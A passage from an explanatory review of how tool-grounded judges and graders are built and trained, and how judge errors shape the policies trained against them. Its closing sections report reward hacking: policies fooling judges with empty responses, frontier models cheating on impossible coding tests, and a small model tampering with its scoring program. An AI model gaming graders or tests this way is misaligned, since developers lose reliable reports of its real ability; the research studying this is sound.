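| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision also gave the least helpful answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose precision and relevance for their main model, which reduced the share of unsupported claims from 55.0% to 31.9%. The number of supported claims rose by 23% even though λ was zero. One reason may be the "+ 1" in the first term. When every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores only 0.5 on that term, while an answer with 20 claims scores 0.95.

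These gains are large, but VeriScore was both the reward and the evaluation metric. The final evaluation used the original implementation with different models, which makes it less likely that the gains come from exploiting one checker's quirks, though no people checked the answers.

### A single verdict on the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the entire answer alongside passages from web pages. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The judge doesn't split the answer into claims, which makes this method two to four times faster than VeriScore. The researchers also download the pages before training, so scoring doesn't require a live search.

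They trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards. The columns for errors each average two benchmarks, and AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge without search | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

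A judge without search made long answers slightly less accurate, which is good evidence for checking facts against outside sources. The binary reward reduced errors the most and kept nearly all of the model's helpfulness. However, its advantage over the VeriScore reward may be smaller than it appears here, because this version of VeriScore seems to have lacked the relevance term that protected helpfulness in the other study.

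In biographies, training cut the policy's claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so it mostly left out claims it would have got wrong. On PopQA's short questions, after training, it responded "I don't know" 55% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though the share of all questions it got right fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%.

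A binary reward can also encourage short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has no errors 77% of the time, but one with 20 claims has none only 36% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues limit this by penalising the policy for moving too far from the original model. When they made the penalty too weak, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers.

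### Later rewards and an attempt to reproduce the gains

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges the policy a fixed price ε for every claim. A correct claim earns 1 − ε and an incorrect one costs ε:

reward = (z₁ − ε) + (z₂ − ε) + … + (zₙ − ε)

Here z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. Adding a claim that has probability p of being correct changes the expected reward by p − ε. Any claim with p above ε therefore raises the expected reward, so the reward doesn't encourage the policy to stop after one safe sentence. An answer that fails a separate relevance check gets −1, regardless of its claims.

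Another method, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), avoids live searches by preparing a checklist of facts and a truthfulness reward model in advance. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares a newer method against both the VeriScore reward and the binary reward.

The published gains may not be easy to repeat. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for training factual models, including the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues but not the binary reward. They could not fully reproduce any of the results. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method, none improved it substantially.

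In the new run, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, while the number of supported claims fell. This is weak evidence against the VeriScore reward, because the run used only 11% of the original training steps and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. A full-length run could still match the original result.

Amatya and colleagues also argue that this reward encourages true but irrelevant claims. The reward does rise with the number of such claims, but training didn't clearly produce more of them. Filtering out irrelevant claims cut the supported claims in biographies by about 12% for the untrained model and 11% for the trained one, and those in answers to general questions by 20% and 25%. The filter was unreliable, since people agreed with only 55% of its removals.

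### Claims that no page settles

Errors can enter at every step, starting with splitting the answer into claims. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Two people who checked 300 of the extracted claims agreed that 24 weren't claims.

Search results more often lack evidence about a claim than contradict it. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. For another 40%, at least one part of the claim was neither supported nor contradicted. Some of these claims were too vague to check, such as one that mentioned "a systematic review" without saying which one.

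VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported when the search results neither support nor contradict it, so a policy is penalised as much for a true but obscure fact as for an invention. But the binary reward penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail goes unpenalised if no retrieved page mentions the subject. This could teach a policy to invent obscure details. Developers have to decide whether it is worse to penalise true claims or to miss invented ones, and the answer may differ between a medical assistant and a tool for local history.

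### Sources that disagree or are wrong

Open disagreement between sources seems rare. In Song and colleagues' study, search results both supported and contradicted part of a claim in only 2.2% of cases.

The choice of source matters much more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against only the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points, and the article supported two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Searching all of Wikipedia may be less restrictive. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE's procedure, and the number of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93. Even with such a high correlation, the Wikipedia version could still consistently find fewer supported claims.

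Errors caused by false web pages are difficult to measure. Song and colleagues' annotators judged claims from the search results, so they would have labelled a myth as supported if a page repeated it. A checker could then score well by making the same mistake. Feng and colleagues, who use retrieved facts to fill gaps in reference answers, warn that a falsehood planted on a web page would pass into their judge's notes. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query, which creates a further risk that it may find pages repeating the same error. Feng and colleagues' judge avoids this risk.

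### Misreading the page

Even when a search finds the right page, the verdict depends on how the model interprets it. When EAVer checks the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, it may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes it easy to pick the wrong year. EAVer was right on 85.1% of the claims for which it had high confidence, 67.3% of those with medium confidence and 80.4% of those with low confidence. Zheng and colleagues think that medium-confidence claims often lead to broad searches, while the rare names in low-confidence claims lead to more precise ones.

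People also disagree about whether search results support a claim. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators reading the same results gave the same verdict on 82% of claims, so a better model wouldn't remove every dispute.

Estimates of how often a checker gets claims wrong vary widely. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. If it accepted and rejected equal numbers, it accepted only about 4% of the unsupported claims, compared with 50% in Zheng and colleagues' test. The two studies used different answers and labels, and probably different models to run VeriScore. If a policy were trained on VeriScore's verdicts, the errors found in the audit would mostly withhold rewards for true claims, while those in Zheng and colleagues' test would often reward false ones.

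## How are judges trained to decide when and how to call tools?

GPT-4o gained little from tools when it chose them itself, so Findeis and colleagues had to build a fixed procedure around it. A developer can instead train the judge to choose tools. Training mainly helps judges that revise their plans after each tool result, a type described in the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), because they have to make this choice repeatedly.

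A judge can learn when and how to call tools by imitating recorded examples of tool use, or by trying different approaches and receiving rewards for the ones that work. Themis, an early system, learns by imitation, while TIR-Judge and OpenReward (also known as OpenRM) learn mainly from rewards.

### Themis imitates recorded tool use

Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built Themis from Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. Suppose the question is "What is the weather like in New York on 2023-06-24?" and the answer is "Sunny". Themis scores the answer in five stages:

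1. **Thought.** It writes whether it needs a tool, and which one.
2. **Action.** It writes the call, here a weather lookup with the city and date.
3. **Observation.** The software runs the call and adds the result to the context.
4. **Rationale.** It writes what the evidence implies about the answer.
5. **Reward.** An extra layer outputs the score.

The first three stages can repeat if the question needs more than one tool. Themis writes an assessment like a judge but produces its score like a scalar reward model.

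Training has to teach both skills, so the loss (the quantity that training reduces) has two main parts:

total loss = ranking loss + α × (tool loss + β × observation loss + ω × rationale loss)

The ranking loss comes from the Bradley-Terry formula:

ranking loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

This loss is 0.13 if the better answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The losses in brackets measure how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in a recorded example. The tool loss covers the thoughts and calls, and the other two cover the tool results and the rationale. Li and colleagues set α to 1 and used β and ω as 0-or-1 switches. With α at 0, Themis would be an ordinary scalar reward model.

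The recorded examples come from TARA, a dataset of 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items, each with a question, a good answer and a bad one. The seven tools are a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, Google, a weather service, a calendar and an encyclopedia lookup. GPT-4 wrote the thoughts, calls and rationales, as well as bad answers meant to be hard to tell from the good ones. People ran the calls and recorded the results. The researchers then discarded examples with formatting errors, failed calls or more than three steps.

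Themis learned when to call a tool by copying GPT-4's decisions. Li and colleagues also describe mixing in data without tool calls to teach the model when it doesn't need a tool. However, every category in their test set involves a tool, so the main results don't show whether Themis learned when not to call one.

### Where Themis gained and lost

The table compares Themis with a scalar reward model built from the same Vicuna-7B, both trained on all the tools together. The number of items in each category can be calculated from the published percentages.

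| Category | Test items | Scalar reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 106 | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Calculator | 154 | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Weather | 158 | 83.5% | 100.0% |
| Code | 189 | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Translation | 300 | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Encyclopedia | 284 | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google | 134 | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Several tools | 144 | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| All | 1,469 | 75.6% | 93.3% |

About two-thirds of the overall gain comes from translation. The scalar model did much worse than chance there, so it must have usually preferred the wrong translations, perhaps because GPT-4's deliberate mistakes read well. Without the translation items, the gain in average accuracy is 7.5 points (from 86.4% to 93.9%), which is still good but much smaller than the overall gain of nearly 18 points.

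Accuracy on Google questions fell by 7.5 points, or ten items. Li and colleagues blame the data, much of which came from Reddit and overlapped with other categories. Their explanation is plausible because when they trained separate models on the Google questions alone, Themis scored 76.1% and the scalar model scored 65.1%. Search also seems inherently harder to learn from than a weather lookup, because a weather service returns the answer, while search results may not contain it.

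Two further experiments each removed one part of the loss. Without the rationale loss, average accuracy fell to 89.3%, and accuracy on questions that need several tools fell from 99.3% to 68.7%. Writing a summary evidently matters most when the judge has to combine several results. Without the observation loss, average accuracy fell to 90.9%, and accuracy on questions that need several tools fell to 73.5%. The second drop is more surprising because the software always supplies the results, so Themis never needs to predict them.

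Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis was using the tool results. They took items that it had judged correctly and changed what the tool reported, for example from "Sunny" to "Raining", which made the good answer wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly, so Themis mostly followed the tool, and it would presumably do the same when the tool was wrong.

The evidence that Themis works on other data is weak. On 150 pairs from a public set of human preferences, it scored 55.0%, only a little better than guessing. After further training on 500 similar items, it scored 70.0% and the scalar model scored 65.8%. When Findeis and colleagues ran Themis on their own factual, mathematical, programming and general pairs, it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%. They warn that they may have set it up incorrectly. Its code tool also needs unit tests for every item, which their data lacked, but that can't explain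 the result on long factual answers.

### How TIR-Judge earns a reward

TIR-Judge learns by trial and error. For each training prompt, it writes eight trajectories, each a full record of its reasoning, code, tool results and verdict. A formula gives every trajectory a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Xu and colleagues use this formula:

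R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × [R_f = 1 and R_t = 1])

The square brackets equal 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The three parts are:

- R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the label. When the judge scores answers one at a time, the better answer must get a strictly higher score than the worse one.
- R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format, so that software can find the code and the verdict.
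- R_t is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls.

Suppose the judge is comparing the two letters that had to be in capitals with at least 40 O's. Three invented trajectories would earn:

| What the judge does | R_c | R_f | R_t | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one working program and picks the right letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Runs a program that crashes, fixes it, and picks the right letter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
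| Runs one working program but picks the wrong letter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training doesn't use these rewards directly. It compares each with the others in its group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

If these three trajectories were a whole group, their advantages would be about 1.41, −0.59 and −0.82. The second would therefore become less likely, even though its verdict is right. But if every other trajectory in the group had picked the wrong letter, the second would be above average and become more likely. The small reward of 0.1 gives the judge something to learn from while it still makes frequent coding errors.

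The formula gives TIR-Judge no reward for using a tool. A correct verdict reached without code seems to earn the full reward, because there is no code to fail. If TIR-Judge learns to run code, it does so because code helps it reach the correct verdict.

In the actual trajectory that Xu and colleagues print for the two letters, the judge makes a single tool call. It first lists the two requirements it will check, then writes a program that counts the capital O's in each letter and compares the letter with an upper-case copy of itself. A letter differs from its copy if it contains any lower-case characters. Both letters pass the count, so the judge uses the comparison to choose between them and picks the right one. This trajectory would earn a reward of 1.

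TIR-Judge also differs from Themis by masking the interpreter's output in the loss. The judge can read the output but isn't trained to predict it, because Xu and colleagues were concerned that it would memorise particular outputs. Themis did better on its own test set when it learned to predict outputs, but did one or two points better on the 150 outside pairs when it didn't. That difference is too small to settle the question, but masking seems the safer choice for a judge that will meet unfamiliar problems.

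### Learning with and without a teacher

An untrained model may write so little useful code that it has few good trajectories to reinforce. Xu and colleagues tried two solutions. The first, TIR-Judge-Distill, starts by imitating about 10,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then moves on to reinforcement learning. The second, TIR-Judge-Zero, has no teacher and improves in a loop:

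1. Reinforcement learning produces a first version of the judge.
2. That version writes four trajectories for each training prompt.
3. A filter keeps the ones with the right verdict, the right format and working code. If a prompt has several, it keeps one, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls.
4. The original model imitates the trajectories that remain.
5. Reinforcement learning resumes from there.

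The researchers ran steps 2 to 5 twice and kept the version that did best on prompts held back from training.

The results suggest that a judge can learn to use an interpreter without a stronger teacher. When comparing pairs on PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored 75.7% and the Distill version 73.0%. Training TIR-Judge-Zero cost more, but still only about $690, compared with $340 for Distill. Imitating the filtered trajectories without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains, which counts against relying on imitation alone, as Themis did.

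The preference for short trajectories also kept running time down. TIR-Judge took no longer to run than the text-only judges in the comparison, despite its tool calls.

### What training added

The difference between giving a judge a tool and training it to use one is clearest when the judge scores answers one at a time. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on the five parts of PPE Correctness.

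| Task | No tools | Interpreter, no training | TIR-Judge-Zero | TIR-Judge-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | 68.7% | 67.0% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics | 64.2% | 72.4% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 56.5% | 54.0% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| Programming | 58.9% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| Instruction following | 57.4% | 34.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Average | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |

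Giving the model an interpreter without training it to use one lowered the average by 4.4 points. The whole drop came from instruction following, and the average on the other four tasks barely changed. Ties earn half a point, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would get 50%. A score of 34% suggests that something went wrong in many runs. The model may have kept calling the interpreter and never finished, as Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did. But Xu and colleagues counted formatting failures in fewer than 1% of cases for the untrained model, so the cause is unclear.

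Almost all of the gain from training comes from mathematics and instruction following, where a short program can often determine which response is better by checking a calculation or counting words. Many of the training pairs came from instructions that a program can check, so we might expect the judge to do well on similar ones. It also improved on IFBench, which is broader and includes many instructions that no program can check. Qwen3-8B scored 55.9% there without tools, 27.1% with the interpreter before training, and about 67% with it after training.

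Training gave Qwen3-8B practice at judging as well as skill with tools, so comparing its accuracy before and after doesn't isolate the effect of tools. To separate the two, the researchers trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with tools was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. Tools therefore explain some, but not all, of the nine or ten points gained in the table.

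Stronger models may need less of this training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no TIR-Judge training, improved from 61.9% to 67.1% on the same test when given an interpreter. It did slightly worse with the interpreter on some other benchmarks, partly because it called it too often.

TIR-Judge can also help choose among a policy's answers. With one attempt per problem, Qwen-2.5-32B solved three of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved four when the most common answer was chosen, eight when the text-only judge RRM-7B chose, and 13 when TIR-Judge-Zero chose by comparing answers in pairs. However, it solved only three when TIR-Judge-Zero scored each answer separately, which is a concern for training methods that need a score for each answer. Paired comparison also gave no advantage with a strong policy. For a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B, the most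 common answer was right on 26 problems and TIR-Judge's choice on 25.

### Facts that an interpreter can't supply

On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, TIR-Judge-Zero scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on mathematics (84.1% vs. 74.9%) but lower on factual questions (64.8% vs. 82.7%).

GPT-4.1 mini, another smaller model, scored similarly, at 60.8%. A Python interpreter can't confirm who directed a film, so TIR-Judge would probably need a search tool to close the gap.

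### How much did TIR-Judge decide for itself?

Xu and colleagues partly decided for TIR-Judge when to use a tool, though they present it as learning this. On prompts about safety and general helpfulness, the format reward R_f is 1 only if the judge doesn't call a tool. A correct verdict after one successful program run therefore earns 0.1 instead of 1. The datasets for these two areas supplied 5,000 of the 26,361 training items, about a fifth.

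The researchers also print separate prompts for judging without tools. These never mention Python, and some ask whether the response is harmless. If the researchers used them to judge responses to the safety prompts, the judge wasn't told that a tool was available.

The rule is a reasonable way to reduce tool calls, since code rarely shows whether a reply is kind or safe. But the judge learns from it to decide by topic, which is only a rough guide to whether a tool is needed. A request for a cheerful birthday message of exactly 50 words looks like ordinary chat, but the judge should still count the words. The rule did not apply to mathematics, programming and checkable instructions, so the judge had to learn whether a program was worth running on those tasks.

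Training on both chat and reasoning tasks still seems to have helped. Judges trained on only one of the two did poorly on other tasks, and the researchers suggest this was because they had seen too few prompts that call for tools.

### OpenReward learns to search

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a judge to search for evidence about long answers. It compares two answers and can search Wikipedia, the research-paper site arXiv, or PubMed, a database of medical research. Like TIR-Judge, it learns from groups of trajectories, but its reward includes a bonus for choosing the right tool:

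R = V + λT if the verdict is right, and R = 0 if it is wrong

V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if the choice of tool is suitable and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. The reward for a right verdict is therefore 1.5 if the judge used the right search tool and 1 if it did not. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0 regardless of how well the judge searched.

Hu and colleagues tested each part of this design by removing it. Without the bonus, the judge mostly stopped searching, wrote shorter assessments and became less accurate. When it received the bonus even for wrong verdicts, it searched far too much, because it could collect points without judging correctly. Doubling the bonus made no significant difference as long as only correct verdicts earned it.

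TIR-Judge learned to use its interpreter without such a bonus, perhaps because code helps a judge earlier in training than search does. A program that counts letters immediately improves the verdict, while an unskilled search often returns nothing useful, so a judge that is still learning gets little reward for searching.

The training data has 27,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, a language model read a document and wrote a question about it. A model then answered the question twice, once with the document in view and once without. Hu and colleagues counted the answer written with the document as the better one, so the pairs needed no human labels. The table shows average accuracy on 2,000 new pairs made in the same way, where guessing would score 50%.

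| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1 7B, a trained text-only judge | 54.2% | n/a |
| RM-R1 7B, further trained on OpenReward's pairs | 68.0% | n/a |
| OpenReward 7B | n/a | 91.3% |

OpenReward scored 23 points higher than the text-only judge trained on the same pairs. This is strong evidence that search helps on this test, but the test suits OpenReward unusually well. The questions come from Wikipedia articles and research papers, so a good search may find the document that one of the answers was based on, which effectively gives the judge a reference.

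Some pairs also contain clues unrelated to facts. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the answer written without the document starts with a statement that "the provided information" doesn't cover the topic. A judge could learn to reject such answers without checking any facts. Clues like this may partly explain why the text-only judge improved by almost 14 points when it trained on these pairs.

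OpenReward's advantage was much smaller on other benchmarks. It averaged 78.5% on RewardBench and PandaLM, another set of human preferences, while the text-only RRM-7B averaged 78.1%. Hu and colleagues point out that OpenReward used far less training data (27,000 pairs against 420,000). But they report 68.3% on RewardBench for RM-R1, while Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% for what appears to be the same model. If the higher figure is right, RM-R1 would beat OpenReward's 77.7% on RewardBench without any search.

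Like TIR-Judge, OpenReward gets some of its tool-use decisions from its prompt, which instructs it to search arXiv for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones, and to give up after two failed attempts. Every training question came from a document, so the judge probably saw few cases where it shouldn't search at all, and learned more about how to search than about when to.

A search doesn't always affect the judge's verdict, either. In one example, OpenReward compares two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It notes that answer A is more detailed, then searches Wikipedia and finds a passage on Slavic influences. It still picks A mainly for its detail. The verdict matched the label, but the judge would probably have given the same one without the search.

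### Newer training methods

Some of the 2026 work uses simpler rewards. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains a judge for mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of how the judge reached it. It also skips prompts on which every attempt gets the same reward, since these offer no comparison to learn from. With 128 answers to choose from, the trained judge based on Qwen3-4B picked a correct one for 79.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 72.4% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2024, it scored 53.3% against 36.7%, a difference of five problems out of 30.

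*AgentV-RL*'s judge also benefited more from extra answers than Qwen3-4B did. On MATH500, going from 32 answers to 128 raised its score by 5.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 2.4. The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from tools and how much from extra training.

Learning when not to call a tool remains harder. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) proposes a method for agents in general that could also suit judges. For each question, it ensures that a minimum number of attempts use no tools, so that training can compare attempts with and without them. If both are equally successful, the tool was unnecessary, and the method favours the attempts without it. It reduces the penalty for tool use on difficult questions so that the model doesn't stop exploring. This would let a judge learn from results when to use tools, which Xu and colleagues fixed by topic, but the method would need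 testing on judges first.

Training is more awkward when the judge's tools act on a live system. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. After an agent finishes a task, the judge can probe the computer to see whether the work was done. The judge first learns to imitate a teacher's checks, using only those that led to a verdict matching an automatic test, and then trains further with reinforcement learning.

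TIR-Judge can write eight trajectories about the same two letters because the letters don't change. To do the same, *VeriCUA* would need eight copies of the computer in exactly the state the agent left it in. Instead, its judge checks each finished task once, and its reward is compared with those from other tasks in the same batch. This comparison is less precise, since the judge may receive a low reward simply because the task was harder.

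## What happens to a model trained against a grounded judge?

A policy learns to write more of whatever its judge rewards, so two judges with the same error rate can produce very different policies. Random mistakes mostly slow the policy's learning, but if some feature of an answer causes the mistakes, the policy can learn to write answers with that feature.

### The expected reward when errors are random

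Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let a be its false-positive rate, b its false-negative rate, and c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − b, and a wrong answer earns it with probability a. One formula covers both cases:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

Every answer's average reward includes a, so that part favours none of them. The policy learns from the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers, which is 1 − a − b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives from this that, in training methods that compare the answers in a group, accuracy rises if a + b is below 1, drifts if it equals 1, and falls if it is above 1.

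If 20 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers (a = 0.05) and rejects 10% of correct ones (b = 0.10) will accept, on average, 18 correct answers and four wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct. The average reward is 0.22. Correct answers average 0.68 above that and wrong answers 0.17 below it. With a perfect judge, these differences would be 0.80 and 0.20, so the judge's errors shrink both by 15% but don't change their signs.

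Training can still improve a model when most rewards go to wrong answers, because each correct answer is more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one. The judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If only two of the 100 answers are correct, it accepts an average of 1.8 correct answers and 4.9 wrong ones, so nearly three-quarters of the rewards go to wrong answers.

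False positives seem to do more damage than the formula suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports code experiments with a + b at 0.7 in which a policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. Training without errors gave 20.8. In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning often means a worse policy.

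### Experiments with noisy rewards

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. In the main experiment, they reversed the results for every program in a group at once. With 20% of groups reversed, the policy scored within one percentage point of a policy trained without errors, and with 30% it scored about two points lower. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. The margins of error are wide, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

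Errors also did less harm when they affected whole groups than when they affected single test results. At a 10% error rate, the best scores were 0.891 and 0.854 respectively, compared with 0.900 without errors. This is probably partly because policies learn from differences within a group. If all eight programs in a group are correct, reversing every result gives them equal rewards, and the policy learns nothing from them. Reversing the results for only one program makes it look like the only failure, so training discourages a correct program.

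Other models can be much less tolerant of reward errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although a + b was only 0.6.

Results on Qwen models may also overstate how much noise training can tolerate. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so the gain must come from something else, possibly from the model having already seen the benchmark. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so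 their results may not apply to other models.

### Errors that repeat

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent across verdicts, but a wrong reference produces the same error every time the question comes up. On that question, the judge rejects every correct answer, so b is 1, and accepts any answer that repeats the reference's mistake. Then a + b is above 1, and the policy learns the wrong answer to that question even if the judge's average error rates are low.

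Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies underestimated this problem because their supposedly wrong training data included correct answers. After removing these, they found that policies trained on wrong references scored 8% to 10% worse in mathematics. Real annotation errors in a set of database questions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. When a tenth of the mathematics references were wrong, the loss was only about 1.5 points.

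Errors tied to an answer's format can do more harm. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a grader with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the format. The grader always gave the same verdict on the same answer to the same question. After training, a small Qwen model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, although the formula predicts improvement because a + b never exceeds 0.65.

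### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied these errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building faults into an otherwise accurate grader. The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, so they could always measure the policy's true accuracy. With an accurate grader, their two small models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy.

Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. So it rejected almost everything at first, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

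False positives did lasting damage. One grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote, and true accuracy stopped improving. In the formula, *a* rose towards 1 as the policy learned, until correct and wrong answers earned the same reward.

Two other graders each accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these faults left the policy at 64.3% accuracy and the other at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

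conditional advantage = average advantage, under an accurate grader, of answers with the rewarded feature

The first word tended to appear in answers with sound working, so its conditional advantage was positive. The policy kept solving the problems, but training gave it little incentive to improve. The second word was associated with answers in which the policy made up its results, and training reinforced that style. A feature that is both rare and harmful usually disappears, because correct answers receive more reward before the policy has produced the feature often enough to learn from it.

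A grader's low initial error rate can therefore be misleading. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. The grader made fewer mistakes initially, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the grader now pushed its answers consistently too high or too low.

### Learned graders in training

Real graders show the same pattern. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using several graders that compared its answers with a reference. Rules alone rejected about 14% of correct answers from a strong model, and the share grew as the models being graded improved. The researchers therefore added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck answers the rules rejected. The policy's average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and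 training took 25.7% longer.

They then fine-tuned the small model to grade more accurately. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training steps, the rewards suddenly rose while accuracy fell, as graded by GPT-4o on a sample of the same policy's answers. The policy had learned to exploit the grader. Its best score was 55.6, barely better than with rules alone, and it later collapsed.

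The original small model was also easy to fool in separate tests, but the policy never exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weaknesses. If so, a grader that is safe with one policy may fail with a stronger one.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing a few words with no content, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently accepted. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten such empty responses, along with the question and the reference answer. The table shows average acceptance rates on questions from many subjects.

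| Judge | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B grader | 0.1% |
| The same type of grader, retrained on empty responses | 0.0% |

A reference evidently can't help a judge that doesn't compare the answer with it. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool either, since Qwen2.5-72B did much worse than the 7B version. The newest general models in the test did far better, and we expect today's frontier judges to reject nearly all of these particular responses. But a policy in training can find weaknesses that no one thought to test.

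### Passing tests without doing the task

Policies can exploit tests, just as they can exploit learned graders. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with coding tasks that have no honest solution, so every pass requires cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally did so more often.

How often a model exploits its grader depends heavily on the task and on what the model can access. In a newer benchmark of agents with tools, included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 13 frontier models exploited the graders between 0% and 22.3% of the time. On a set of logic puzzles, one model passed the checker on up to 74% of hard tasks without finding the rule the puzzle asked for.

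Training can make cheating almost universal. In one experiment, a small model, Phi-4-mini, had access to the program that scored its code. By the end of training, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and could solve only 1.2% of the problems. But many policies never learn to cheat. In another experiment with this kind of access, only two of eight policies did.

Cheating can also spread through training examples. When six models first imitated a stronger model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Developers who select training solutions only by whether they pass the tests may therefore include some that cheat.

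Weak tests are less dangerous if the policy can't learn what they miss. In another study from the survey, incomplete tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2. The share of wrong programs that the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 steps. The missing cases probably differed from problem to problem, which would leave the policy no general trick to learn.

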